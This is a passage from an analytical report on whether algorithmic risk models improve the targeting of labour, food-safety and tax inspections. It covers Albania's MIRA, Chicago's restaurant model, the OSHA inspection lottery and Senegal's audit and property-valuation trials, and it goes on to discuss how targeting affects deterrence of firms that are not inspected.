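The model uses the negative binomial distribution for g, which suits counts that vary widely from case to case. As an invented example, if Φ is 0.6 and g(0) is 0.5, then 80% of all cases will record zero, and three-quarters of those zeros don't indicate whether the farm complied. The model estimates this split from the overall pattern, but it can't determine which kind of zero a particular farm has.

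They found that the number of violations was associated with a state's average farm size, its number of agricultural establishments with fewer than 20 employees, and its poverty rate. Most of the other factors also described a state or a type of crop, so two melon growers in the same state would get much the same prediction in a given year, even if one paid its workers properly and the other didn't. The predictions could help an agency divide investigators between states and crops, but they are of little use for choosing which farms to investigate.

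One factor, the length of the period in which the alleged violations took place, did vary between individual cases. Investigators know that length only after investigating, so an agency could not use it to plan a visit.

Unlike the Greek and Albanian teams, the researchers compared versions of their model by the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Allowing for extra zeros improved the score from 30,184 to 28,509 (lower is better). The model therefore describes past cases better, but the score can't be converted into precision or recall.

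### What MIRA has found since 2024

Albania has used MIRA to help plan inspections since 2024, and about 63% of planned inspections found informality or undeclared work. Precision in the earlier test was almost the same, at 63.63%, but this is probably a coincidence. The test counted only undeclared work, and its data excluded firms that had only other violations. "Informality" is broader, because the inspectorate also applies the word to people who work without a written contract.

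The annual report of the inspectorate (ISHPSHSH in Albanian), *Raporti Vjetor 2025* (2026), includes figures for checking the 63%. In 2025 inspectors made 6,434 planned inspections and found 1,132 informal workers, counted separately from those who only lacked a contract. Even if each worker was found in a different inspection, at most 17.6% of the planned inspections found one. MIRA guided "over 50%" of the planned inspections, so even if all 1,132 workers were found in those, the share would be at most about 35%. The 63% must therefore cover more than undeclared workers, or refer to a different set of inspections.

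ISHPSHSH also cites its "strike rate", which rose from 20% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, as evidence of better targeting. The rate is the number of informal workers found divided by the number of inspections, so ten undeclared workers in one kitchen count as much as one in each of ten kitchens. The table breaks the rate down by type of visit. Its figures come from ISHPSHSH, except the number of informal workers found in 2024, which comes from Scan TV's *Informal employment increases by 27% in 2024*.

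| Type of visit | Inspections, 2024 | Informal workers per 100 inspections, 2024 | Inspections, 2025 | Informal workers per 100 inspections, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 7,374 | 18 | 6,434 | 18 |
| Thematic (including repeat visits, advice and employers' requests) | 1,448 | 58 | 1,652 | 45 |
| After complaints or accidents, or at random | 1,038 | 40 | 1,446 | 49 |
| All | 9,860 | 26 | 9,532 | 27 |

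Planned inspections found the fewest informal workers per visit in both years and did not contribute to the rise between 2024 and 2025. In 2025 they made up 67% of all inspections and found 44% of the informal workers. The head of the inspectorate's risk analysis section, quoted by Huibregtse, said that about 68% of informal employment cases came from planned inspections and called this a noticeable improvement on unplanned ones, but that percentage depends on how many inspections are planned.

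The result is similar for violations of any kind. ISHPSHSH reports that 76% of inspections planned by risk found a violation, compared with 79% of all firms inspected that year. It takes the 76% figure as proof that its risk analysis is accurate.

None of this shows that MIRA works badly. Visits after a complaint or an accident start with evidence that something is wrong, and many thematic visits return to firms where inspectors have already found problems. Planned visits also have purposes other than finding undeclared workers. Only 10% of the 2025 plan was aimed at informality, while 28.6% was for safety and 27.7% was for firms that had never been inspected. Such a plan may be better overall, even though it will find fewer undeclared workers than one that concentrates on them.

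It is also unclear how much of the work MIRA directs. The chief inspector's figure of 85%, which Albanian Daily News also reported, matches the 8,086 inspections in 2025 that ISHPSHSH describes as risk-based. But that count combines planned and thematic inspections, and MIRA guided just over half of the planned ones, or about a third of the total.

To find out what MIRA adds, the inspectorate would need a control group of workplaces chosen without it and inspected in the same months, by the same inspectors, for the same offences. Choosing them by lottery would show how much better MIRA is than chance, while choosing them by the old red-flag rules would show whether the new system was worth building. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate MIRA's effect, because the labour market, the inspectors' priorities and the definition of informality may have changed in the meantime.

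ISHPSHSH may already have the start of such a group. It classed 208 of its 2025 visits as random, up from 74 in 2023, but it combines their results with those of visits after complaints and accidents. Inspectors found 269 informal workers in 963 complaint visits. That leaves 441 workers for the 483 random and accident visits, or 91 per 100 visits, about five times the rate for planned visits. A few large sites could account for this, or inspectors may have found most of the workers after accidents. But if they found many of them on random visits, MIRA would be missing many informal workers.

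With 208 visits, the inspectorate could estimate the share of firms with undeclared workers to within about five percentage points, if it really chose which firms to visit by lottery. It would have to weight the results, because two small regions, Dibër and Gjirokastër, had about 40% of the random visits but only 12% of all inspections.

Random visits would also be a good test of the Norwegian labour inspectorate's tool, which sorts workplaces into risk groups. If the tool works, inspectors should find violations more often in the highest-risk group than in the lowest, including at workplaces the tool did not select.

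### Chicago's food inspections after the pilot

Even a model that does well in a careful test can be hard to assess once an agency starts using it. Chicago's health department has used a model to help schedule routine restaurant inspections since January 2015. The city published the model's code and data, which allowed outsiders to examine it. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examined the model after more than three years of use.

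The city trained the model on 17,075 inspections, of which 14.1% found a critical violation, meaning an immediate danger to health. It then simulated a new schedule for 1,637 later inspections, from September and October 2014, with the highest-scoring restaurants first. Under this schedule, inspectors would have reached restaurants with critical violations an average of 7.4 days sooner than they did. The first half of the visits would have included 69% of those restaurants, compared with about 50% in a random order. The effect varied widely, and inspectors would have reached some of these restaurants later than they did.

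The simulation assumed that a restaurant with a violation on one day would have had the same violation on any other day in those two months. Kannan and colleagues doubted this, because violations involving food temperature were more common in warm weather. An inspector who arrives a week earlier may also find no violation because the refrigerator has not yet broken down.

They also compared inspections before and after the model's introduction. If the model was helping inspectors find problems sooner, routine visits should have found violations at least as often as before. Visits after complaints should have found them no more often, because inspectors would already have dealt with many of the problems. Both rates rose. Department staff thought changes they had made after feedback from the state could explain the increase, and restaurants opening and closing may also have played a part. The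 model may have worked as intended, but the gain in the simulation could not be confirmed from the city's inspections.

Another problem was that the model's strongest predictor was which group of inspectors had last visited the restaurant. One group had found critical violations on 40.6% of its visits and another on 2.4%. Some of that gap may reflect the restaurants they were sent to, but some inspectors were probably stricter than others. The first 234 visits in the simulated schedule included all 99 restaurants last seen by the group with the highest rate. Inspectors found critical violations at 43 of them, so the predictor looked very good in the test. But if strict inspectors tend to return to the same restaurants, the model is partly predicting their strictness, and its predictions will get worse when the department retrains or reassigns those inspectors. A model trained on labour inspectors'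 files could have the same weakness.

Chicago also tried a system called FINDER, which flagged restaurants by analysing Google users' searches and locations for signs of food poisoning. Inspectors found violations in 52.3% of the inspections it prompted, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections over the same months. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, while there were 9,495 routine ones, so it led inspectors to about 70 offending restaurants and routine inspections led them to more than 2,100. A system that flags only the most obvious cases can have excellent precision and still leave most violations to be found by other means.

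Chicago was better placed than most labour inspectorates to find out whether its model helped, because it eventually inspects every restaurant. It could have kept the old schedule for a random half of the restaurants and compared how soon inspectors found violations in each half.

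## Does targeting by algorithm achieve more than existing selection?

A model that is good at finding violations may still achieve little if inspections change nothing or inspectors ignore its list. Two studies that measured results seem to contradict each other. In the United States, Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting different workplaces. In Senegal, the tax authority used a formula to choose half of its audits, and those audits found much less evasion than the ones inspectors chose.

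### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The American study was possible only because OSHA had too few inspectors. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year, nearly all with at least 40 employees. OSHA put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers, more than five times the private-sector average, and those on the secondary list averaged 7.0.

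Each of OSHA's 81 area offices received the names in its own district. If an office could not visit every workplace on its primary list, software drew batches from the list at random, as it still does today. An office moved on to its secondary list only after trying every workplace on the primary one. Researchers cannot use lists that an office finished, because those lists have no uninspected workplaces for comparison.

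The lists for 2001 to 2010 had 91,831 entries, each for one workplace in one year. About 30,800 came from lists where an office had drawn only some of the names. Johnson and colleagues then removed workplaces that had closed, those that did not qualify for a visit (mostly because of a recent inspection), and those that OSHA had listed only because it doubted their injury reports. That left 16,141 cases. The lottery had picked 6,977 of them and passed over 9,164.

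Inspectors had visited 73% of the workplaces the software drew by the end of the following year, and 78% by the end of the fourth. By then they had also visited 28% of the workplaces the lottery had passed over, because a later draw could select them. The effect of being drawn therefore differs from the effect of being inspected. Being drawn reduced serious injuries by just under 4%, while an inspection reduced them by 9%, or 2.4 injuries per workplace over five years. The researchers estimated the cost of a serious injury, including medical care and lost wages, at about $53,500 in 2018 dollars, so the average inspection prevented about $128,000 in injury costs.

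The estimate is imprecise. The effect of being drawn is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate. But there are good reasons to believe it. The researchers published their plan before estimating the effect, and chose their statistical method without looking at which workplaces the lottery had picked. The effect grew slightly when they left out employers that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping. Serious injuries also fell at workplaces whose injury rates were just high enough to put them on a list, compared with those just below the cut-off. In an earlier California study by the same researchers, which they describe in The Regulatory Review, random inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

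### Simulating a different list

The researchers next estimated how many injuries OSHA would have averted with other selection rules. They used Super Learner to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have if it was not selected in the lottery, and a causal forest to estimate how many of those injuries an inspection would avert. Super Learner combines several prediction algorithms and gives the most weight to those that do best on cases held back from training.

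To test a rule, the researchers trained the models on a random half of the 16,141 cases and then scored the other half. The rule would have sent inspectors to the highest-scoring workplaces in that second half. The real lottery had selected some of these workplaces and not others, so the researchers could compare the injuries that the two groups later reported. This step is the most important because it measures the benefit from what happened at those workplaces rather than relying on the model's own estimate. They then multiplied the result by the number of workplaces that the rule would have selected from OSHA's full lists.

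The multiplication assumes that workplaces outside the lottery resemble those in it. This seems safe for predicted injuries, since the predictions were about as accurate outside the lottery as inside it.

OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries if it had sent its inspectors where the causal forest predicted the largest effect. Ranking workplaces by predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many. Either rule could have meant as many as 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, a benefit worth up to $850 million. Johnson and colleagues' 2019 working paper had given slightly higher estimates, with over twice as many injuries averted and a value of more than $1 billion.

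The simpler ranking did surprisingly well, given that the most dangerous workplaces are not necessarily the ones where a visit helps most. The likely reason is that workplaces differ much more in how many injuries they have than in how they respond to an inspector. If every visit cut injuries by 9%, it would prevent 5.4 injuries at a workplace that would otherwise have 60, but only 0.9 at one that would otherwise have 10. A visit to the second workplace would have to cut injuries by 54%, six times as much, to prevent as many. A few workplaces may be that responsive, but the causal forest has to identify them from noisy data, and its errors cancel some of the gain.

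Part of the improvement may have little to do with machine learning. OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate, while the models predicted the number of injuries. A plant with 100 full-time workers and a rate of 15 has 15 injuries a year, and a plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has 80. OSHA would have ranked the small plant higher, but by the same arithmetic, a 9% reduction would prevent about one injury a year there and seven at the large plant. An agency might get some of the benefit by using a spreadsheet to multiply each workplace's injury rate by the size of its workforce.

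With random splits, a model could learn from the 2009 list and then choose workplaces for 2003, which OSHA could never have done. The researchers therefore also trained models on the 2001–2006 lists alone, applied them to 4,785 cases from 2007–2010, and compared the results with those of models trained on all ten years. The rules seem to work without data from later years. Among workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, being drawn averted 0.79 serious injuries a year according to one set of models and 0.97 according to the other. Among those with the highest predicted effects, it averted 0.59 and 0.66. The study's appendix is inconsistent about which figures belong to which set, but the differences are small compared with standard errors of about 0.3.

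However, the study measures injuries over the year of the list and the four years after it. If the models trained on 2001–2006 used the same measure, their training data included injuries from as late as 2010, which OSHA could not have known about in 2007. An agency that waits five years for complete injury data will always be using an old model.

No agency has used any of these rules. The simulation assumes that inspectors would be as effective at the newly selected workplaces as they were at the old ones. It holds the number of inspections constant, but a ranking by number of injuries favours large sites, which may take longer to inspect. It also leaves out any reaction by employers who aren't inspected, because the researchers found no sign of one in their data. The models only reordered lists that OSHA had already drawn up with a red-flag rule. More than half of the entries were in manufacturing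 and only 38 were in construction, so the results provide no evidence about small construction firms.

### Half of Senegal's tax audits

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all their cases themselves, with few formal guidelines. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018) notes that inspectors with this much discretion can use what they know informally about a firm, but that it also leaves more room for misjudgement, bias and corruption. Researchers and the tax authority then split the annual programme, so that inspectors chose about half of the cases and most of the rest were selected by risk score.

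The score was a red-flag rule, not machine learning. The first accounts of the trial, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021) and their January 2022 update, explain how the researchers built it. They merged four years of tax returns with records from customs, government purchasing and firms' trading partners. Four indicators picked up discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its customers reported paying it. Six more picked up anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Discrepancies counted for more because a poor profit margin may only mean the business is doing badly. The researchers set the weights by judgement, added up the points and ranked firms within each tax office.

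The score used a formula rather than machine learning so that inspectors could understand why it had picked a firm, and because few past audit results existed in digital form to train a model on. In an early trial, a machine-learning model predicted past evasion about as accurately as the formula.

In the most recent results, reported in the current abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers also tested a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

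These figures have changed a great deal over the life of the project:

| Version | Were the algorithm's audits carried out? | Evasion they found |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4 points less likely to start | About the same share of turnover |
| April 2024 | Less likely | A similar amount |
| September 2025, original abstract | 18 points less likely | 89% less |
| September 2025, revised abstract | 17 points less likely | 47% less |

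The 2022 results came from incomplete data, which the researchers planned to replace with audit records they were digitising by hand. In the April 2024 abstract of *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Brockmeyer (2024) still reported similar amounts of evasion and added that the algorithm's audits were faster. The drop from the original 89% to 47% is harder to explain, since both figures describe the same trial. The 47% figure appears with the reproducibility package by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026). Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), ran the code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. That makes 47% the better figure to use, though it shouldn't be relied on heavily because the estimate has changed so much.

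The early finding of equal evasion rates also differs less from the later result than it appears to. Inspectors preferred large firms, and the firms they chose had 50 to 80% more revenue than those chosen by the score. If both groups evade the same share of revenue, the firms chosen by the score yield 33 to 44% less money. That is a loss for a treasury, but a labour inspectorate might see it differently, because a smaller employer is no less important if its staff are just as badly underpaid.

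### Cases that nobody opens

Senegal's tax inspectors knew which cases the algorithm had selected because the tax authority marked them "New methods" in the inspectors' spreadsheets. The authority told inspectors to work through all their cases in a set order, but it couldn't make them do so. It offered no reward for completing the algorithm's cases, and the law did not allow it to change inspectors' pay. In the 2022 results, inspectors were more reluctant to start the algorithm's full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year, than its desk audits.

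This reluctance can explain only part of the shortfall in detected evasion. Suppose inspectors complete 70% of their own cases and 53% of the algorithm's, and each audit finds the same amount of evasion. The algorithm's half of the programme would then detect 24% less. With the same 17-point gap in completion rates, unopened cases could account for the whole 47% shortfall only if inspectors completed just 36% of their own cases. Unless completion rates were that low, audits of the algorithm's firms must also have found less, because those firms owed less, their evasion was harder to find, or inspectors put less effort into cases they had not chosen.

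Inspectors may have left some cases unopened out of good judgement rather than obstruction. They started fewer of the algorithm's cases even among firms of similar size, so they may have seen something in the file that the score didn't reflect. An agency could test this by hiding where each case came from and requiring inspectors to complete a random sample of the cases they would rather skip.

Telling inspectors why a firm was chosen seems to help a little. In Senegal, researchers randomly picked some desk audits and gave inspectors the firm's combined data or its three main risk flags. Inspectors were then more likely to start the audit, but they found no more evasion.

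A trial in Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows that automation can also delay cases after they have been selected. Managers there normally assign cases to analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) replaced some of those decisions with automatic assignment, and the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving the complicated cases to the experienced analysts, and the software did not. A much simpler change, suggesting a completion date for each case, raised the share by about 4 points.

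OSHA's lottery had a milder version of the same problem. After four years, the programme had still not visited 22% of the workplaces drawn. Some had probably closed or become ineligible, but OSHA's offices did not reach every workplace even though they had to work through one batch before starting another. Inspectors under weaker rules are likely to skip more of the list, so a simulation that assumes they will visit every workplace on it overstates the gain.

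### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal's tax authority has also taken part in a trial in which an algorithm did better than officials. The country taxes property on its annual rental value but has hardly any reliable information on rents, because most agreements are informal. Officials used to walk through a neighbourhood and estimate what each building would rent for. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested an alternative during Dakar's first digital property census. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one, officials estimated values as before. In the other, officials recorded each building's features, and a formula combined these with satellite data to estimate its value.

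Certified assessors separately valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark. The formula's values were 45% closer to the benchmark than the officials' estimates. Values from a simpler formula that used only location and built area, with no information from officials, were 56% closer.

The officials' main weakness was undervaluing expensive buildings. The most expensive fifth of properties should have faced a tax rate of 8.6%, but on the officials' values the effective rate was 1.7%, lower than the 3.8% on the cheapest fifth. Under the two formulas, the top fifth's effective rate rose to 5.2% and 6.6%.

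The researchers concluded that officials undervalued expensive buildings because they did not know what such buildings were worth, and that more training or experience would help little. Because a wealthy owner can pay for a low estimate, the researchers tested for corruption by showing officials photographs of buildings and asking for values in a setting where nobody stood to gain. The officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they had in the field. They also did so whether or not they had met the owner.

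The more detailed formula, which used 18 features per property, was more accurate than the simpler one on the calibration data. It lost that advantage in the field because officials entered some features wrongly, such as the type of cladding, according to a World Bank blog post about the study. A labour inspectorate could have the same problem if it trains a model on carefully cleaned files and then runs it on the raw data inspectors enter.

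The formulas were also more accurate than officials on the cheapest properties, according to the World Bank post, but they were more likely to set too high a value. Officials seem to have used local knowledge, and the formulas' lead was much smaller when officials had met the owner or when the building was rented out. For a government that wants to avoid overvaluing cheap properties while keeping overall accuracy high, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend having officials value the cheapest fifth and using the simpler formula for the rest.

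### Why the results differ

In both the American and Senegalese audit studies, a hand-written rule did worse than the alternative, so the studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. OSHA's rule relied on two-year-old injury rates and did worse than machine learning in simulation, while Senegal's relied on discrepancies in tax records and did worse than experienced inspectors in practice. Neither study compared machine learning with experienced inspectors in the field, although many labour inspectorates now have to choose between the two.

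| Study | Algorithm | Alternative | Did officials act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Machine learning trained on reported injuries | Red-flag rule followed by a lottery | No |
| Bachas and colleagues | Risk score with weights set by hand | Inspectors' own choices | Yes |
| Knebelmann and colleagues | Formulas fitted to assessors' valuations | Officials' own estimates | Yes, for the detailed formula |

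How well an algorithm selects targets depends a lot on whether it could learn from measured examples of what it was meant to predict. In the OSHA study, every surveyed workplace reported its injuries, whether or not it was inspected. In Dakar, assessors valued 4,916 properties, and the researchers fitted their formulas to those values. Nobody had comparable data on how much tax each Senegalese firm evaded, which Knebelmann and colleagues give as one difference between their study and the audit trial. Labour inspectorates have data like OSHA's for reported injuries, but for undeclared work and unpaid wages their position is much closer to that of Senegal's auditors.

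The data on each firm were also limited. Records from customs, the state or trading partners existed for only about 28% of Senegalese taxpayers. In the preliminary 2022 results, selection by risk score was more likely than selection by inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such records, and less likely among firms without them. It would be sensible for a labour inspectorate to let a model rank the employers that appear in several registers and leave inspectors to choose among those that appear in only one.

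The answer also depends on how much the officials already know. Senegal's audit inspectors tended to specialise in an industry or a district, so they may well have known which importer had a new warehouse and which accountant to distrust. The officials in Dakar's property census had much less information. A veteran construction inspector is probably more like the auditors, and a new recruit covering every industry in a region more like the property officials, so the same model could choose workplaces to inspect better than the recruit but worse than the veteran.

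Simulations also tend to show larger gains from algorithms than field trials do, because every selected case goes ahead in a simulation. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns of Italian sole traders to estimate that detected evasion would rise by as much as 38% if the authority replaced the least promising 10% of its audits with ones chosen by an algorithm. Their method allows for officials having chosen the audits used to train the algorithm, and the change to audit selection is modest. But no Italian auditor has had to act on the new list, and the Senegalese experience suggests that some would avoid doing so.

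In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) extend the same approach using Pakistani income tax. For each taxpayer, they estimate how much money an audit recovers immediately, how it changes later tax payments, and how much it costs to carry out. A labour inspectorate could make similar estimates, with back pay or repaired machinery as the immediate result and fewer injuries or fuller wages as the later one. It would need to follow employers for years after each visit, which few inspectorates seem to do.

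### What enforcement does to the firm

The $850 million in the OSHA study is the value of the injuries averted, and does not include the cost of inspections to employers or any effect on jobs. In the earlier California study, the researchers looked for effects on companies' survival, employment, sales and payroll. Toffel told Capital & Main that "we never saw any evidence of inspections causing harm".

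Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked OSHA's surprise inspections to confidential census data and found a more complicated pattern. He compared inspected plants that OSHA fined with similar inspected plants that it did not. After a fine of less than $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% relative to the unfined plants, and the probability of closure fell by about half, or half a percentage point. After a larger fine, employment fell by about 1% and the probability of closure rose by 70%.

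According to Watson, a fine can help a business because managers overlook some safety measures that would pay for themselves, and an inspection forces them to act. Protecting construction workers from lead often takes little more than washing their clothes properly, and it saves the employer money on sick leave and compensation. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, takes ventilation equipment and regular monitoring, which cost much more than the employer gets back. OSHA's average fines are in line with this, at $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride. Heavily fined plants also had to pay recruits 4.4% more, which Watson attributes to a damaged reputation.

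OSHA did not choose at random which plants to fine, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries. Watson matched plants on their recorded characteristics and checked that fined and unfined plants had followed similar trends before the fines. However, a plant with a serious violation may have been badly run in ways that the data do not capture, and likely to close even without a fine.

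His results are compatible with the Californian ones. The California study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, so gains at some firms could have cancelled out losses at others. In the OSHA lottery, about 15% of the 16,141 cases had no later injury data, often because the workplace had closed. Missing data was no more common among workplaces that the lottery had picked, so inspections are unlikely to have closed many workplaces overall.

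For targeting, the differences between plants matter more than the average. Ranking workplaces by expected fines would send more inspectors to plants with hazards that are expensive to fix, where the danger to workers may be greatest and jobs are most at risk, while ranking them by number of violations might find more problems that are cheap to fix but that managers had overlooked. The OSHA simulation cannot show which is better because it counts only injuries, and neither Watson nor the California team tested a targeting rule.

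## Does targeting deter firms that are not inspected?

When Johnson and colleagues simulated better OSHA target lists, they counted only injuries at workplaces that inspectors would have visited. Small changes at other workplaces could matter just as much. If inspectors visit 1% of workplaces and reduce injuries there by 9%, a 0.1% reduction at the other 99% would prevent about as many injuries, assuming injuries are equally common in both groups. A new targeting rule could therefore lose its benefits if it made uninspected employers slightly more careless.

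### When it pays to break the law

Economists usually start from a simple model in which a firm weighs what it would save by breaking the law against the penalty it expects. The firm complies if

p × F > s

where p is the chance of an inspection, F is the fine and s is the saving. The model assumes that inspectors notice every violation and that the owner cares only about the average financial result.

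Suppose an agency can inspect 10 of 100 firms a year, the fine is 50, and each firm would save 4 by violating. If the agency picks firms at random, each has a 10% chance of a visit, so the expected penalty for violating is 5. That is more than the 4 saved, so all 100 comply.

Now suppose a model flags 20 of the firms, and the agency makes 8 of its visits to them and 2 to the other 80. A flagged firm has a 40% chance of a visit and an expected penalty of 20, far more than is needed to deter it. The others have a 2.5% chance and an expected penalty of 1.25. If they know how the visits are allocated, all 80 will break the law. The inspectors would find only two of them, so the agency could tell little from its records about how badly the policy was working.

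Whether targeting deters uninspected firms depends on what firms know. If they know only that the agency inspects 10 firms in 100, and none can tell whether the model has flagged it, each will estimate its chance of inspection at 10% and comply. Keeping the flags secret therefore lets the agency concentrate its inspections on flagged firms while still deterring the rest.

An agency that can't keep its rule secret can still target firms, but less sharply. A firm in this example complies if its chance of a visit is above 8%, because 8% of 50 is 4. Seven visits are enough to keep the 80 unflagged firms above that level, which leaves three for the flagged firms.

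| Known rule | Expected penalty, 20 flagged firms | Expected penalty, 80 other firms | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visits at random | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 8 visits to flagged firms, 2 to others | 20 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 3 visits to flagged firms, 7 to others | 7.5 | 4.38 | 100 |

Light targeting can even deter more violations than a pure lottery. If flagged firms would save 7 rather than 4 by violating, the lottery's expected penalty of 5 would not deter them, but an expected penalty of 7.5 under light targeting would.

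Deterring firms takes many more random visits than checking a model does. Albania's 208 random visits in 2025 may be enough to estimate how many firms its model misses, but they gave each business only about a one in 600 chance of being visited, which would deter very few. Complaints can make up some of the difference, except in industries where workers rarely complain. If a violating firm in the example also had a 6% chance of a visit prompted by a worker's complaint, an unflagged firm's total chance would be about 8.5%, and it would comply again.

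The case for disclosure is strongest when an agency has too few inspectors to deter everyone. With 4 visits for the 100 firms, random selection gives an expected penalty of 2, and all of them violate. If the agency announces that it will make all 4 visits among 40 named firms, those firms expect a penalty of 5 and comply. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), which is mainly about school exams, makes this argument using traffic police. When police are few, they should tell drivers which roads they are watching, because at least nobody will speed there. Secrecy is better when police are plentiful or fines are high, because drivers then slow down everywhere.

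OSHA seems to have too few inspectors for fines to deter many violations. A draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), a study of OSHA's press releases, calculated that the average inspection from 2009 to 2013 led to just over $4,600 in penalties. At about one inspection every 190 years, the expected penalty is about $24 a year. Even a fine ten times as large would cost less than most guard rails, so the model predicts that almost every employer would ignore the rules. But the average inspection found only two violations. Employers evidently have other reasons to comply, such as insurance premiums, the higher wages they must offer for dangerous work and a wish not to hurt people, or they greatly overestimate the chance of an inspection. The model is therefore more useful for predicting whether a new targeting rule will raise or lower compliance than for predicting how many firms will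 comply.

It is also doubtful that firms treat the chance of an inspection and the size of the fine as interchangeable, as the formula implies they do. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, studied American mines between 2004 and 2009. Mines did not become safer when penalties rose and the inspection rate stayed the same, but they did when inspections became more frequent under the higher penalties. If employers elsewhere react similarly, an agency can't easily make up for neglecting low-scoring firms by threatening them with larger fines.

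### Employers near OSHA's cut-offs

Johnson, Levine and Toffel could test whether a higher chance of inspection changes behaviour on its own, because two nearly identical employers on either side of the cut-off for an OSHA target list could face very different risks of a visit. They found that crossing the cut-off for the primary list raised the chance of an inspection in that year or the next by 31 percentage points, and crossing the cut-off for the secondary list raised it by 30 points.

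To separate the effect of the threat of an inspection from the effect of an inspection itself, they looked only at workplaces that OSHA had not selected for a visit, either because the workplaces were not drawn in the lottery or because the local office had never started on the list they were on. If the threat alone made employers more careful, workplaces just above a cut-off should have had fewer serious injuries the following year than those just below it.

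In the three comparisons, injuries above the cut-off were the same as below it, about 3% lower and about 2% higher, and chance could easily explain both differences. The first two estimates have margins of error of 10 to 12 percentage points, so they do not rule out an effect as large as the 9% reduction from an actual inspection. The third is more precise and would rule out a fall of more than about 4%, but it comes from areas where the local office never reached its secondary list, so employers there may have had less reason to fear an inspection.

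An employer who knew the cut-off could have left an injury or two out of its report to stay below it. If many had done so, there would be an unusually large number of workplaces just below the cut-off and a gap just above it. The researchers also checked for this pattern and did not find it. Li and Singleton (2017) studied the same programme in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* and, according to Johnson and colleagues, found no such bunching either.

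One explanation is that employers don't care about the threat of inspection, but it is at least as likely that they didn't know about it. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived. Employers filling in the survey could not have known what number to stay below, because the cut-offs depended on injuries from two years earlier and usually changed each year. The main cut-off for the primary list was 14 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2002, 12 in 2006 and 11 in 2008, and from 2009 it varied by industry.

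The financial stakes were also low for a workplace with 40 or more employees. At the average penalty of about $4,600, an extra 31 percentage points of risk adds roughly $1,400 to the expected fine.

The researchers used this test to defend their simulation, and it is reasonable evidence for that purpose. If employers did not react to OSHA's old lists, they would probably not have reacted to different lists that they knew equally little about. But these employers were like the firms in the example that can't tell whether the model has flagged them. The test is therefore little evidence of how employers would react to a rule they know, and that is when the example predicts widespread violations.

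### How firms learn a secret rule

Employers can learn a good deal about a secret rule from experience. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied this process in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September while the fish breed. Government monitors visited outdoor markets and fined vendors who were selling it. The researchers randomly varied how often the monitors came and whether their schedule was predictable. They also sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake.

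The visits reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Visits on a predictable schedule became less effective over time because vendors moved their sales to other days and other markets. Frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. Vendors learned from each visit how the monitors worked, and many responded by hiding the hake and selling it to customers who asked for it. The researchers concluded that an agency may do better to make fewer visits, even when visits are cheap.

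They explain the first kind of learning with a formula for how a vendor updates her belief about the chance of a visit:

belief = (a + visits so far) ÷ (a + b + periods so far)

The numbers a and b describe the initial belief about the chance of inspection and how firmly it is held. In the example of the 100 firms, a firm with a = 1 and b = 9 starts with a belief of 1 in 10, and so complies. After two years without a visit, its belief falls to 1 in 12, or 8.3%, and complying is still just worthwhile. After three years, its belief falls to 1 in 13, or 7.7%, which reduces the expected penalty to 3.85, and the firm starts to break the law. It does so because no inspector has visited, without knowing the formula behind the risk score.

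If the firm had held the same belief ten times as firmly, with a = 10 and b = 90, it would have taken 26 years without a visit to change its mind. How long the secret lasts therefore depends on how much attention firms pay to their own experience, which nobody seems to have measured for employers. Random inspections have a similar problem. In a fair lottery, 73% of all firms would go three years without a visit, compared with 93% of unflagged firms under targeting. An agency that relies on chance therefore has to remind firms that they could be inspected.

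A machine-learning model with dozens of features is harder for employers to work out than a rule about part-time staff. But a chain with 300 shops can look for patterns in which ones inspectors visit, and an accountant with 200 small clients can do the same. Retraining the model regularly would make inspections harder to predict only if the new version sends inspectors to different firms.

How hake sellers behave is an imperfect guide to how employers will. A vendor decides every morning whether to sell illegal fish, but a factory can't install a machine guard just for the day of a visit. The comparison is closer for undeclared work, because an employer who expects an inspector can tell unregistered staff to stay at home that day.

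### What firms hear about inspections elsewhere

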